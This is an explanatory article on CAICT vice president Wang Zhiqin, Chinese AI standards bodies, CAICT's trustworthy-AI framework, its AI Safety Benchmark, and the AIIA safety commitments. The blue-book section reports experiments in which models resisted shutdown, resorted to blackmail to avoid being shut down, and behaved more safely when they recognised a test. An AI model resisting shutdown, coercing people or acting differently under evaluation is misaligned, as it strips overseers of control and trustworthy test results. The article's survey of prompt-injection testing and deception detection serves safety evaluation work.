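# Wang Zhiqin on AI standards and trustworthy AI evaluation in China

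## Who Wang Zhiqin is and the institutions she speaks for

Wang Zhiqin (王志勤) is a Chinese specialist in telecommunications standards and a vice president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). CAICT grew out of a telecommunications research institute and now writes many of the standards that Chinese companies apply to their AI models. It also tests the models and runs the secretariat of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), an association of more than 1,400 companies and institutes. Wang does not make law in this role, but her remarks are of interest because her institute turns broad government aims for AI into specifications and test procedures, and because she came to AI from a field where Chinese engineers have done the same for decades.

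### A career in mobile standards

Most of Wang's public statements concern mobile networks. *Work Together for 5G* (Wang, 2017) describes the Chinese market two years before commercial 5G services began there. China had 849 million 4G users at the end of April 2017, 41% of the world total. By February 2021 Wang was a vice president of CAICT. Beijing Review's *China's 5G solutions* (2021) is an English version of an interview she gave to the newspaper Guangming Daily under the same title.

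Her other main post is head of the IMT-2030 (6G) Promotion Group. IMT-2030 is the name used by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, for the sixth generation of mobile networks. China set up the group in 2019 to work on 6G technology and standards, run trials and cooperate with other countries. Wang was its head by December 2023, when she discussed its plans on China Central Television. Citing that broadcast, Global Times' *China aiming for 6G commercialization by 2030* (2023) reported that China had begun 6G experiments in 2022 and expected commercial service by 2030.

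Accounts of the broadcast differ on the timing of the 6G standard. Global Times reported that Wang expected it to be ready around 2025. SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standards work for European standards bodies (and spells her name "Wang Zhiqing"), reported that she expected work on it to start that year. SESEC's version is almost certainly right, since 3GPP, the international body that writes mobile specifications, only began its 6G studies in 2025.

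Wang still held both posts on 24 November 2026. *中国信通院王志勤：6G将与AI双向赋能* (2026), from the business news service Yicai (第一财经), reports that she read out a declaration on the principles of 6G development at a conference that day.

It is not unusual for a CAICT executive to lead such a group. According to the biography in Boao Forum for Asia's *CAO Shumin* (2016), Cao chaired the equivalent group for 5G while president of the institute. In both generations, then, the person coordinating China's operators and equipment makers came from the ministry's research institute rather than from a company.

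This background is relevant to AI, although standards work differently in the two fields. A mobile standard fixes the signals that a phone and a base station exchange. A laboratory can check those signals with instruments, and a phone that departs from the standard may fail to connect, so phone makers have a strong reason of their own to conform. An AI model that falls short of a reliability specification keeps working, and engineers can reasonably disagree about how to measure reliability. An AI standard therefore has little effect unless a regulator or a customer cares about the test result.

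### CAICT and the ministry

CAICT dates its history to 1957 and took its present name in 2014. It is a public institution directly under MIIT, which regulates telecommunications and sets policy for much of Chinese industry. The institute has no regulatory powers, but its work is hard to separate from the ministry's. ITU's biography *WANG Yapeng* lists one CAICT official's employer as "CAICT of MIIT" and the job as responsibility for ITU activities in China. Another official is deputy director of CAICT's international cooperation department and also runs the general office of the secretariat for MIIT's ITU committee, according to ITU's *WANG JIAN*.

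People also move between CAICT, which drafts and tests AI standards, and MIIT, which issues them. Yu Xiaohui was president of CAICT in April 2026, and on 20 September the State Council, China's cabinet, made him a vice minister of MIIT. The state news agency Xinhua (新华网) announced the appointment in *国务院任免国家工作人员* (2026).

AI is only part of what CAICT does, as the headlines collected in DoNews' *中国信通院* show. The institute counts the phones that manufacturers ship in China each month (21.9 million in September 2026, down 21.7% from a year earlier), and it estimated the country's "wireless economy" at 7.9 trillion yuan for 2024. It also runs laboratories under the name Tai'er. In 2022 the French operator Orange authorised one of them to test the antennas of 5G phones, and that October the ITU recognised another as competent to test equipment against ITU standards. CAICT had an established business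 testing other firms' products against written specifications well before it began working on large models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots.

Wang sometimes speaks for the institute across this whole range. At its annual outlook conference in December 2024, she presented ten trends in information and communications technology for the coming year and a forecast that China's digital economy would reach 80 trillion yuan by 2030.

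Wang's own words are a small part of the public record on AI, which consists mostly of institutional documents. A typical one is 中国信通院's *人工智能产业发展研究报告(2025 年)* (2026), CAICT's yearly study of the AI industry. Its preface describes growing global competition over AI standards and a Chinese effort to build a full system of them, and in the copyright notice CAICT asks anyone who quotes the study to credit the institute. Such a document shows CAICT's position but is weak evidence of what any one vice president thinks.

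Other people also speak for the institute on AI standards more often than Wang does, including Wu Tongning, deputy head of CAICT's AI research institute. In October 2026, the Qilu Evening News published an interview with Wu, *视频｜中国信通院人工智能研究所巫彤宁：AI要落地，标准要先行* (王, 李 and 王, 2026), whose headline means roughly that standards must come first if AI is to be put to use.

### The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance

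CAICT and other organisations founded the AIIA in October 2017, under the guidance of MIIT and three other government bodies. Its members include companies that build AI, companies that buy it, and research institutes. They do the detailed work in committees and working groups, each with its own subject, and the whole alliance meets several times a year.

SESEC's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* reports that the alliance (AIIA) had 1,439 member organisations and 45 working groups at its plenary in Beijing on 3 February 2026. Nearly a quarter of the members, 337, had joined during 2025. In the same year the AIIA published 58 technical specifications and 13 research reports, and held 223 industry events. New working groups covered agriculture, ports and firms that install AI for other businesses. At the plenary, the alliance released a second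 version of its safety benchmark for large models.

More than 150 people attended the AIIA data committee's first meeting of 2026, in March, according to SESEC's *AIIA Data Committee Convened First Plenary Meeting of 2026* (2026). Wu also spoke there, about how the quality and governance of data limit what companies can do with AI.

The speakers in February give a fair picture of who does what:

- Yu Xiaohui, then still president of CAICT, reviewed the alliance's year and set out its priorities for 2026.
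- Wei Kai, head of the AIIA's General Group, presented the annual report. Wei is also secretary-general of MIIT's technical committee for AI standards, and so has a hand in both the alliance's specifications and the ministry's.
- Wang Jiangping, a former vice minister of MIIT, chairs the AIIA's Strategic Committee, which the alliance created in 2025. He explained the government's plan for AI in manufacturing. He is a different person from Wang Zhiqin.
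- Gan Xiaobin, deputy head of MIIT's science and technology department, spoke for the ministry.

SESEC does not mention Wang Zhiqin in its summary of this meeting or of the next one, in April. A one-page summary of an event with 300 delegates leaves out nearly everyone who was there, so the omission is poor evidence about whether she has a role in the alliance. But the priorities the speakers announced are those of Yu and the ministry's officials, and it would be wrong to quote them as hers.

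On governance, Gan asked in February for new security tools and stronger self-regulation by industry. Yu's list for the year included a national platform for testing and validating AI, and self-discipline among companies. When the alliance met in Wuhan in April, Yu pointed to the spread of AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, and to new risks, both to private data and from the abuse of permissions. He said safety governance had to advance alongside deployment.

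Gan went further at the plenary on 18 August, which the technology outlet TMTPost (钛媒体) covered in *工信部甘小斌：加快智能芯片等关键核心技术攻关*. He said that MIIT would start a pilot programme of ethics review and build safety governance that covers the full life cycle of an AI system. In an ethics review, a committee ordinarily examines a project's risks before it goes ahead, which is a firmer control than self-regulation.

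These were statements of intent in speeches mostly about growth. Gan listed four tasks in February and four in August, and safety governance came last both times, after subjects such as AI chips and the use of AI in factories. In August he described it as a safeguard for the other three. The order of a list is weak evidence of priorities, but it fits the purpose of the AIIA, which is to develop the AI industry. The alliance's safety work, including the voluntary Safety Commitments it published with 17 companies in December 2024, is part of that effort.

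### National, industry and group standards

Whether a Chinese AI standard is binding depends on its type. The Standardization Law, which China's legislature revised in 2017, sets the basic rules.

| Type | Who issues it | Does it bind? | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory national standard (code GB) | The national standards authorities, with the State Council's approval or authorisation | Yes | Rules for labelling AI-generated content, in force since September 2025 |
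| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | The national standards authorities | No | Basic security requirements for generative AI services |
| Industry standard, also "sector standard" | The ministry in charge of the industry, such as MIIT | No | MIIT's first standard on embodied intelligence (AI in robots and other machines) |
| Group standard, also "association standard" | Associations, learned societies and industry alliances | Only on members who agree to adopt it | Standards of the China Communications Standards Association (CCSA) |

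Only the standards in the first row are directly binding by law, and the law limits them to matters such as health, safety and national security. The bodies closest to Wang work almost entirely on standards in the lower two rows. A recommended standard can still become compulsory in practice, for instance when a regulation refers to it or a buyer writes it into a contract.

SESEC's *AIIA Partners with MIIT/TC01 and CCSA/TC602 to Advance AI Standardization* sets out how the AIIA and two partners intend to divide the work, as they explained at the April plenary. Work starts in TC602, CCSA's committee for AI, which has 14 working groups and studies subjects that are not yet ready for a standard. It has asked for papers proposing such subjects. When a proposal matures, CCSA may publish it as an association standard, or it may pass to MIIT/TC1, MIIT's technical committee for AI, as material for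 an industry standard. The AIIA's role is to connect this process with the companies that will have to use the results.

Wei Kai is secretary-general of the MIIT/TC1 committee. By April 2026 the committee had more than 1,000 member organisations and eight working groups, and 23 of its industry standards had been issued. Another 261 were still under preliminary study or proposed as formal projects. The subjects include the evaluation of large models, safety governance, and which companies count as part of the AI industry.

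SESEC sees this as part of a competition among China's own standards bodies, and thinks it raises the status of industry standards and so of the ministry behind them. That seems plausible. National standards pass through authorities that MIIT does not control. The ministry can issue an industry standard by itself, and faster, though nobody has to comply with it.

Gan offered a partial answer to that problem in his August speech. He listed producing influential "de facto standards" (事实标准) among the tasks for the coming period, meaning specifications that companies follow because their customers and competitors already do, whatever their legal status. Mobile networks have many such standards. An AI safety test is less certain to become one, because a developer whose model scores badly has good reason to ignore the test unless buyers or officials start asking for the score.

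## How CAICT defines trustworthy AI, sets standards and tests models

Dated remarks by Wang Zhiqin on trustworthy AI, AI standards or the testing of large models are hard to find, even under her Chinese name, though she may have spoken about them at events the press did not cover. The best guides to CAICT's approach are therefore the institute's publications and her colleagues' talks. Her colleague Wang Yuntao has lectured on this topic, and his views are easy to mistake for hers because they share a surname.

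### The 2021 white paper

CAICT set out its idea of trustworthy AI (可信人工智能) in the *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, published in July 2021 with JD Explore Academy, a research arm of the online retailer JD.com. The preface quotes Xi Jinping, who told the Politburo in October 2018 that China must ensure AI is secure, reliable and controllable, and it cites the G20's AI principles of June 2019. CAICT and JD wanted to turn such principles into engineering practice. They also recommended more legislation, commercial insurance for AI, and caution in research on artificial general intelligence.

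The framework has five requirements. In the slides *Trustworthy AI framework and best practices*, Wang Yuntao (2023) charted the measures a company should take for each requirement during design, testing and operation. The table explains the requirements and gives some of the measures.

| Requirement | What it means for a developer | Measures in design and operation | What a tester can check |
|---|---|---|---|
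| Reliable and controllable | The system withstands attacks and a person can take over | Design for human takeover, protection against attacks on the model, monitoring | Security and robustness |
| Transparent and explainable | People know that they are dealing with AI and can find out what it does | Labels, explanations of the system's purpose and algorithms | Explainability, and whether results can be reproduced |
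| Data protection | The system does not leak personal information | Data risk assessment, differential privacy (adding noise so that results reveal little about any one person) | How the developer collects, uses and stores data |
| Clear responsibility | Somebody answers for harm | Logs, training records, a compensation mechanism | Whether an outcome can be traced to its cause |
| Diversity and inclusion | The system treats its users fairly | Broad data samples, a range of products, feedback channels | Fairness |

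Some items in the last column are much easier to test than others. Robustness is fairly easy to quantify. A tester can slightly alter a thousand photographs and count how often a face recognition system changes its answer. Testing responsibility is closer to an audit, since the tester mostly checks whether logs exist and are complete.

Fairness is harder to test because the tester first has to choose a definition. If two groups of borrowers repay loans at different rates, a lender's model generally cannot have the same error rates for both groups and also give scores that mean the same risk in both. Wang Yuntao's chart includes a fairness test but does not specify which definition to use.

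CAICT wanted tests, he wrote, because "empty talk" about trustworthy AI was not enough, programmers find it hard to solve ethical problems, and some scholars think companies use AI principles as moral whitewash. His examples date from before the chatbot boom. In one, researchers at the Chinese firm RealAI reportedly unlocked 19 phones with specially made glasses that fooled face recognition.

He made specific recommendations for systems like these. The operator of a recommendation algorithm should log what users did and what the system showed them, so that a reviewer can check the records later. A company that makes synthetic video should add a visible label for viewers and a hidden watermark for regulators.

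Chatbots fit the scheme less well because they can produce almost any text, so a tester cannot list the right answers in advance. *大模型可信赖研究报告*, a December 2023 report on large models by CAICT's cloud computing institute and the AI company SenseTime, lists security holes, privacy leaks, bias and malicious use among the risks. Ant Group, Alibaba and Baidu contributed to the report.

None of this is unique to China, as the American think tank MacroPolo pointed out soon after the white paper came out. Its *Beijing’s Approach to Trustworthy AI Isn’t So Dissimilar from the World’s* (2021) also noted that trustworthy AI had no widely agreed definition anywhere.

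### What the 2026 blue book adds

In January 2026 CAICT published a blue book on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理蓝皮书*. Its framework, "two horizontals and three verticals" (两横三纵), combines management and technical measures across development, deployment and use. The 2021 framework mostly concerned a single company that designs, tests and runs its own system. By 2026 a hospital might be running a model that one company had trained and another had installed. CAICT points out that a company building on someone else's model cannot inspect the training data and can only add filters or a reference database afterwards.

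It therefore gives each party its own work:

- Developers screen training data, fine-tune the model for safety and attack it themselves before release (red-teaming).
- Those who deploy the model scan the surrounding software for vulnerabilities and install guardrails that block dangerous requests.
- Those who run the service control access, label the output and watch for problems such as users becoming emotionally dependent.

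The blue book also covers risks from the model's own behaviour. CAICT cites experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, even when explicitly told to allow it. It also cites a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down in 84% of runs, and research suggesting that some models behave more safely when they recognise a test. In the 2021 framework, "controllable" meant largely that a person could take over, and these experiments raise the possibility that a model would try to prevent a person from doing so.

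CAICT tests AI models itself but is candid about the limits of such testing. It writes that methods for identifying and testing AI risks are seriously inadequate (严重不足), that problems such as bias and hallucination (confident false statements) are hard to standardise or quantify, and that different institutions' test results are hard to compare. Its AI institute has nevertheless measured hallucination rates above 10% in language models and above 30% in models that also handle images.

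### From a requirement to a rating

A CAICT requirement affects a company once it becomes a written specification with a test. CAICT drafts these specifications with industry. In March 2026 it began writing standards for AI assistants that act on a user's behalf, working through the AIIA's Software Intelligence Committee, according to GMT8 Press' *China Institute of Information and Communications Standards initiates the development of standards* (2026).

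On 15 April, a working group of CCSA, the communications standards association, met in Yichang to discuss a draft industry standard on the security of AI terminals (phones and similar devices). Kuaishou, a short-video company, hosted the meeting. According to CAICT, device makers, chip designers, security firms and telecom operators attended.

Drafts of general AI standards go to two committees, CCSA's TC602, set up in March 2018, and the ministry's MIIT/TC1, set up in December 2024. SESEC's *CCSA/TC602 and MIIT/TC1 Deepen Collaboration for AI Standards and its Applications* reports that CCSA's chairman, Wen Ku, described their cooperation at a meeting in July 2025. The committees coordinate a preliminary review of proposals and divide the work, and a successful draft becomes either an association standard or an industry standard.

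CAICT then tests models, usually only if the company asks. SenseTime's *A First in China* describes one such test, a "Trusted AI" evaluation of multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. CAICT's AI institute launched the evaluation in January 2025, based on the standard Technical Requirements and Evaluation Methods for Multimodal Foundation Models. SenseTime's SenseNova model received Level 4+, the highest grade, and the company announced that it was the first in China to do so.

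So the company gets a grade it can show to customers. The grade is not a licence, and a company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public still has to complete a separate security assessment and file with the authorities. A test with "Trusted AI" in its name is also not necessarily mainly about safety. The title of the standard SenseTime met, for example, suggests a broad check of technical quality.

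The same is true of the national standard for evaluating large models, *人工智能 大模型 第2部分*, which China's market regulator (SAMR) and standards administration (SAC) issued in February 2025. Its chapter on metrics has two parts, covering how well a model understands its input and how well it generates output, so a model could do well on both and still give dangerous advice.

### The national plan and the count of standards

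MIIT issued the national plan for AI standards, the *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System*, in 2024 with the Communist Party's cyberspace office and other bodies. The plan sorts standards into seven areas, one of which is safety and governance. The others range from basic terms and computing hardware to uses in particular industries. The target was more than 50 new national and industry standards by 2026.

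China seems to have passed that target easily. On 26 August 2026 Xin Guobin, a vice minister of MIIT, told a press conference that the country had developed nearly 200 key AI standards, as Xinhua's *我国已成功研制近200项人工智能关键标准* (2026) reported. The People's Government of Hunan Province published an English version the next day, *China Has Formulated Nearly 200 Key Standards for AI Sector* (2026).

Neither report breaks the figure down, so it is hard to know what Xin was counting. MIIT/TC1 had issued only 23 industry standards by April, so he must have included other types, perhaps national standards or texts still awaiting publication. The figure is good evidence that Chinese standards bodies are busy, but Xin did not say how many of the 200 deal with safety, so it is only weak evidence about how safe Chinese models are.

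Chinese officials and state media also want foreign partners to use these standards. An opinion piece in the overseas edition of People's Daily on 1 December 2026, *让人工智能标准成为国际合作“通用语言”*, called for AI standards to become a "common language" of international cooperation. It argued that countries are moving from discussing the technology to working out how to write shared rules.

### AI Safety Benchmark and its second version

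CAICT's main safety test for large models is AI Safety Benchmark, which it runs through the AIIA and started with more than 30 other organisations. In the blue book CAICT puts its size at more than a million test items and more than 20 methods of attack. One of these is prompt injection, in which the tester hides instructions in material that the model has to read. The items cover more than 30 types of risk in three groups:

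- "bottom lines and red lines", the usual Chinese phrase for content that the rules forbid, which includes some political speech;
- data security;
- social ethics.

In the part of the benchmark for models that write code, for example, CAICT's testers took fragments of real open-source programs, turned them into risky requests and then applied attack methods to the wording. This produced more than 15,000 items across 9 programming languages, 14 kinds of task and 13 attack methods, or about nine items per combination if they were spread evenly.

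SESEC describes version 2.0, from the February 2026 plenary, as a testing system built on the alliance's own platform for large-model security. Its five dimensions are content, protection, application, scenario and frontier. The change makes sense because a model that is safe in a chat window can be dangerous when it has access to a company's email.

The published results are much less detailed than the description of the test. The blue book contains no scores for named models and no formula for combining a million answers into a score. CAICT has since invited companies to register for its first safety assessments of 2026, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* in ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. Because companies choose whether to register, those that expect a bad result can stay away.

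### What "15 to 30 percent" measures

CAICT's best-known figure on model safety appeared in April 2026, in an article published by the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation. In it, "Yu of the CAICT" says that mainstream language models worldwide "still have 15 to 30 percent of safety-related issues" to address. This is presumably Yu Xiaohui, then the institute's president. At the Boao Forum on 25 March, he had urged companies to secure their models and agents, according to GMT8 Press' *Yu Xiaohui, Dean of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology* (2026). The figure may come from that speech.

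Yu probably meant that models gave unsafe answers to 15 to 30% of the questions in a CAICT test, although the sentence literally means that developers have yet to fix 15 to 30% of known safety problems. The article does not identify the test, the models or the number of questions, so readers cannot check this interpretation or compare the figure with another laboratory's.

The mix of test requests can double a model's reported rate of unsafe answers. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 5% of plainly worded harmful requests and to 55% of those that a tester has disguised with an attack method. One laboratory sends 800 plain requests and 200 disguised ones, gets 150 unsafe answers (40 to plain requests and 110 to disguised ones), and reports a rate of 15%. Another sends 500 of each, gets 300 unsafe answers (25 and 275), and reports 30%.

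The model is the same in both cases. If *w* is the share of disguised questions, the expected rate is 5% + 50% × *w*, so a laboratory could get any result from 5% to 55% by changing only that share.

The failure rate also depends on the scoring rule. If the tester asks the model each plain question five times and counts a failure when any answer is unsafe, the 5% rate rises to about 23%, assuming the attempts are independent.

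Test results are more informative when each type of test is reported separately. In *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with standard benchmarks, deliberate attacks, questions in several languages and checks against regulations. They published a ranking and a safety profile of each model, showing where it fails. CAICT's 15 to 30% figure would be far more useful if CAICT broke it down by type of test.

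### The same institute writes, tests and hosts

Many of the companies whose models CAICT tests also belong to the alliance it runs and help it write the standards. A tester in that position might make its tests too easy, or be lenient with a company whose help it will need for the next standard. SenseTime co-wrote the 2023 report on trustworthy models with one CAICT institute, and another CAICT institute later gave SenseTime's model the top grade. In the blue book, CAICT also thanks Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, which all develop large models, for their guidance and support.

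This is not evidence that anyone manipulated a result. SenseNova may have been a good model, and a standard written without AI engineers would probably be a bad one. Telecoms institutes have long combined these roles without making their measurements worthless. But a safety test, unlike a radio test, depends on someone choosing the questions and judging the answers, which gives the examiner much more room to favour a developer.

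CAICT is also not the only tester, since the city of Beijing has opened its own data and AI security testing centre (Beijing Municipal Government, *Beijing Data & AI Security Testing Center Inaugurated*, 2026). A second tester helps only if outsiders can compare its results with CAICT's, and CAICT itself says such comparisons are difficult. The obvious remedy is for CAICT to publish the scores of every model it tests, including poor ones, and let an outside laboratory repeat a sample of the tests.

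### Harmful content and dangerous capabilities

AI Safety Benchmark may also be testing the wrong thing. Most of the risk types CAICT describes concern the content of a model's answers: forbidden content, leaked data and unethical advice. A model that refuses every such question might still be able to help design a pathogen once somebody removes its safety training, or might work around its operator's instructions when it runs as an agent. A refusal test does not measure what a model can do, and a single question and answer gives it little opportunity to escape anyone's control.

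The blue book itself supports this criticism. In its survey of testing by industry bodies, CAICT cites the AIIA's benchmark as an example of content safety testing. Its examples of testing for dangerous capabilities are the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, and METR, an American evaluation group. For detecting deception, it also cites foreign research, such as honeypot tests, in which a tester disguises a check for hidden abilities as a routine task.

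Content tests can still help against serious harm. A model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, even under 20 kinds of attack, is less useful to most people who would misuse it. The "frontier" dimension in version 2.0 suggests that CAICT knows about the gap, though the blue book does not specify which tests belong to that dimension.

The criticism seems right about the first version of the benchmark, but it is unclear whether it applies to the second. It would be much weaker if CAICT published frontier tests in which a model works for hours with real tools, along with the results for leading Chinese models. Even then, readers would need to interpret a good score carefully, because some models behave better when they recognise a test, according to research CAICT cites.

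## The AI safety commitments of Chinese companies

CAICT can grade a model, but the developer decides whether to test it before release and whether to put anyone in charge of acting on the result. In December 2024, 17 companies made promises about these decisions in the AIIA's Safety Commitments (人工智能安全承诺), a document of six pledges.

### Who signed

Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, reports in its newsletter *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) that the companies endorsed the pledges on 24 December. The English text, China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), lists the signatories by their registered names, some of which are hard to recognise. "Beijing DeepQuest" is DeepSeek, "Shanghai Xiyu" is the start-up MiniMax, and "Beijing Volcano Engine" is the cloud business of ByteDance, which owns TikTok.

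Most of China's leading model developers signed the commitments. The signatories include Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, Ant Group, China Mobile and China Telecom's AI subsidiary. Among the start-ups are DeepSeek, MiniMax, 01.AI and Zhipu, which now trades as Z.ai. The other five are SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek, Fourth Paradigm and the security company 360. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, is the most obvious missing company.

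Neither Concordia AI nor Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, who wrote the main English analysis of the pledges, mentions Wang Zhiqin in connection with them.

The companies describe the pledges as self-regulation under "the oversight of all stakeholders". The text sets no penalties or deadlines and assigns no one to hear complaints. Even so, Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, thinks MIIT's implicit backing gives the pledges weight, because Chinese industry initiatives usually follow government priorities. A company that signs but doesn't follow through may disappoint MIIT, which regulates much of its business.

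### The six pledges

The first pledge, on organisation, requires a company to name a leader for AI safety, set up a specialised team to assess risks, and manage those risks from development through to deployment. The company must also set "realistic" risk baselines and take appropriate safety measures when it releases a model as open source. An outsider could ask who the leader is and how many people work on the team, but would find it much harder to learn whether the team has ever delayed a launch.

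Signatories promise to have specialists test each model by attacking it before they release or update it. For large models, they give priority to understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and to performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. Much of this is ordinary quality control for business customers. Outsiders can test the released model, but they see the company's earlier results only if it publishes them. The pledge also sets no pass mark, so a company could release a model that got terrible results without breaking this pledge.

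The data pledge covers training data and user data. Companies must look for data poisoning, in which someone plants false or malicious examples in the training data. They must also encrypt business data, control access to it and prevent the model from revealing it. A researcher can try to get a finished chatbot to reveal private information, but checking the encryption or the training data would require an auditor with access to the company's systems.

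Infrastructure security is even harder to judge from outside, because the public would normally learn of a failure only after a breach. Signatories promise to monitor their hardware and software, carry out regular penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in), and prepare an incident plan with clearly assigned responsibilities.

Transparency is the easiest pledge to check. A company must disclose how it governs safety, what its model can do, where it is suitable and what its limitations are. It can use the model's documentation or a service agreement to warn the public of risks. Anyone can look for these documents and compare them across companies. But the text sets no minimum level of detail, so a vague paragraph in the terms of service might be enough.

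Finally, companies promise to research frontier safety, including bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and in robots, and to share their findings. Outsiders can read the published papers but have no way of knowing whether a company withheld an alarming result.

### Comparison with the Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul that the British and South Korean governments organised. Singer found similar and sometimes identical language in the AIIA's pledges, and concluded that the Seoul text had probably inspired them directly.

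| Subject | Safety Commitments (China, December 2024) | Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul, May 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Name a safety leader and set up a specialised team | Assign roles, responsibilities and resources |
| Testing | Red-team models before release or update; test reliability in fields such as healthcare and finance | Assess severe risks before and during training and before deployment |
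| Limits on risk | "Realistic" risk baselines, with no definition | Thresholds above which a severe risk is intolerable |
| Duty to stop | None | Do not develop or deploy a model if its risks cannot be kept below the thresholds |
| Data and infrastructure | Detailed promises on training data, user data, penetration tests and incidents | Mainly cybersecurity, to protect unreleased models from theft |
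| Open-source models | Appropriate safety measures | No separate clause |
| Transparency | Disclose safety governance, capabilities, limitations and risks | Similar, plus a public safety framework and fuller information for governments |
| Research | Frontier risks, and AI that helps with social problems | Risks to society, and AI that helps with global problems |

The rows on limits and stopping matter most. "Baseline" (基线) could mean something like a threshold, and the Seoul signatories also choose their own thresholds, but the Chinese text sets no consequence for crossing one. Suppose a developer finds that its new model gives a novice real help in making a toxin. Under the Seoul text, the company should already have decided how much help is too much, and it must not release the model if it cannot fix the problem. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*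 (2024) reported that promise. Under the Chinese text, the company should manage the risk and inform the public of it, but it may still release the model.

Singer suggests that the omission came about because the Chinese government wanted AI to lift growth and, after its earlier crackdown on technology companies, did not want to appear to overregulate them. That is plausible. A lack of Chinese interest in thresholds does not explain the omission. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a risk framework with Concordia AI that has red lines for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and self-replicating AI. The two organisations also checked 18 models against it.

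The Chinese pledges are stronger in other areas. Singer points to their fuller treatment of data and infrastructure, and to their clause on open-source models, an area where companies like DeepSeek compete especially well. The clause addresses a real problem, since a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, but "appropriate" measures could mean almost anything.

### The Commitments Framework of July 2025

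On 26 July 2025 Yu Xiaohui, then president of CAICT and secretary-general of the AIIA, released an expanded version at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Representatives of Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), another institute under MIIT, joined him. CAICT published the text of this Commitments Framework (中国人工智能安全承诺框架) in Chinese and English.

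It has seven pledges, and the first five are essentially the old ones. The seventh is new and covers international cooperation. Companies promise to join global discussions of AI safety, share their experience of assessing and preventing risks, and help narrow the gap between those with access to AI and those without.

The research pledge also changed, and companies now promise to study how people might misuse AI in frontier fields and to prevent misuse in "high-risk scenarios". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) welcomed the slightly greater attention to frontier safety but noted that the text does not define these risks and no longer mentions agents or robots. The revision put more weight on people who misuse AI and removed the phrase about "uncontrollable elements", which was the only explicit reference to AI that its operators cannot control.

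At the same session Yu warned that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. The Framework does not name any of these dangers, although they may be what it means by high-risk scenarios.

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) hosted the session, and its members formally launched the Framework. Eight universities, laboratories and institutes, including CAICT, had announced the association in Paris that February. They present it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries. Zhao, writing for Tsinghua's institute for AI governance, describes it as a platform for dialogue and cooperation with foreign research institutions.

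CnAISDA is quite different from the British institute, which tests models itself. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, found that CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad and leaves testing to members such as CAICT. Later that year, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) reported that it had no dedicated staff or budget. However, a representative of China's main economic planning agency publicly confirmed at the Shanghai session that it has official support.

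The association's founding document called for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that might threaten humanity. Five months later, its members launched a set of company pledges that included no such thresholds.

Differences between the Chinese and English versions also suggest that foreign readers were an important audience. The Chinese preamble describes self-discipline as a key to winning the trust of society (社会信任), whereas the English preamble refers to the trust of "the international community". The pledges may still be sincere, but a document can help China's standing abroad without changing much inside a company.

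### Disclosures and tests since the signing

CAICT followed up by asking the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying out the pledges, including how they had organised their safety teams and what data they used for safety tests. It encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk and referred them to the safety frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic.

The results went online that July on a website that CAICT and the AIIA set up. It had brief summaries of 43 common practices, about seven for each of the original pledges. Concordia AI judged the summaries relatively generic, with little detail about what individual companies do. They would not have helped a customer much in comparing how seriously Baidu and Tencent take red-teaming.

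The site also listed five new signatories, which brought the total to 22. They were the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the cybersecurity firms Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms equipment maker ZTE. Moonshot was still not listed.

AI Frontiers described DeepSeek as conspicuously absent from this second round. I would be a mistake to read much into that.

Concordia AI counted the five companies as joining the original 17 signatories, which included DeepSeek, and the association's members launched the new text. The original signatories may therefore not have needed to sign again.

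CAICT had also promised to support the Framework through "test verification" (测试验证). The closest it came was in November 2025, when it published tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, three companies that had signed the pledges. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* gives the results. CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models refused fewer than 40% of requests that used advanced attack methods, and resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose.

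By CAICT's standards, 11 of the 15 models posed a medium or high risk, though all came from companies that have promised rigorous testing. The promise to test therefore guarantees little about the models that reach the public. This does not prove that any company broke its promise, because the companies may have released some of the models before they signed, and the testing pledge sets no pass mark.

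In the report that accompanied these tests, CAICT gave loss of control over very advanced AI a medium-low priority, because it considered the harm very severe but unlikely in the near term. The February 2026 version of its benchmark, however, includes loss of control among its frontier risks, along with deception and misuse in dangerous fields, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. The first results that year were for agents that run on phones and similar devices. These agents seldom produced harmful content, but many had trouble refusing unsafe or malicious tasks.

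The tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the new risks. According to ChinAI, CAICT planned to run them in June and July, then issue certificates and publish results. CAICT has usually published results without naming the models, which makes them much less useful for checking whether a particular company has kept its commitments.

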